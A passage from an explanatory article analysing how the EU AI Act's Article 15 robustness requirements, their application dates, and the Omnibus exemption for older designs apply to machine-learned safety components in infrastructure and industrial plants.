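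Article 15 sets no failure rate and doesn't specify what kind of attacker the system must withstand, so its requirements depend largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted. It accepts technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, as a way to make a system robust. A maker could therefore meet part of Article 15 by adding a laser scanner instead of improving the model.

For infrastructure, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to AI safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. It would cover a learned model that shuts down a boiler at a plant like the Polish ones. The AI Act's recitals exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so an intrusion detector at the same plant is probably outside the rules.

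Refineries and chemical plants are not on that list. The vessel might still come under Article 15, because the EU's law on pressure equipment remains in Section A. If the owner replaced the fixed trip with a machine-learned one that needed outside assessment, the article would apply from 2 August 2028. The requirements for the mobile machine will depend on what the Commission writes into the delegated act.

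The Omnibus exempts older designs, which could discourage updates. A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those at many municipal utilities, must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private water company could still buy a system in 2031 that never had to meet Article 15. It is unclear from the recitals whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, the maker would have a reason not to retrain a model even after researchers publish an attack that defeats it, although the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to fix vulnerabilities may counter that incentive.
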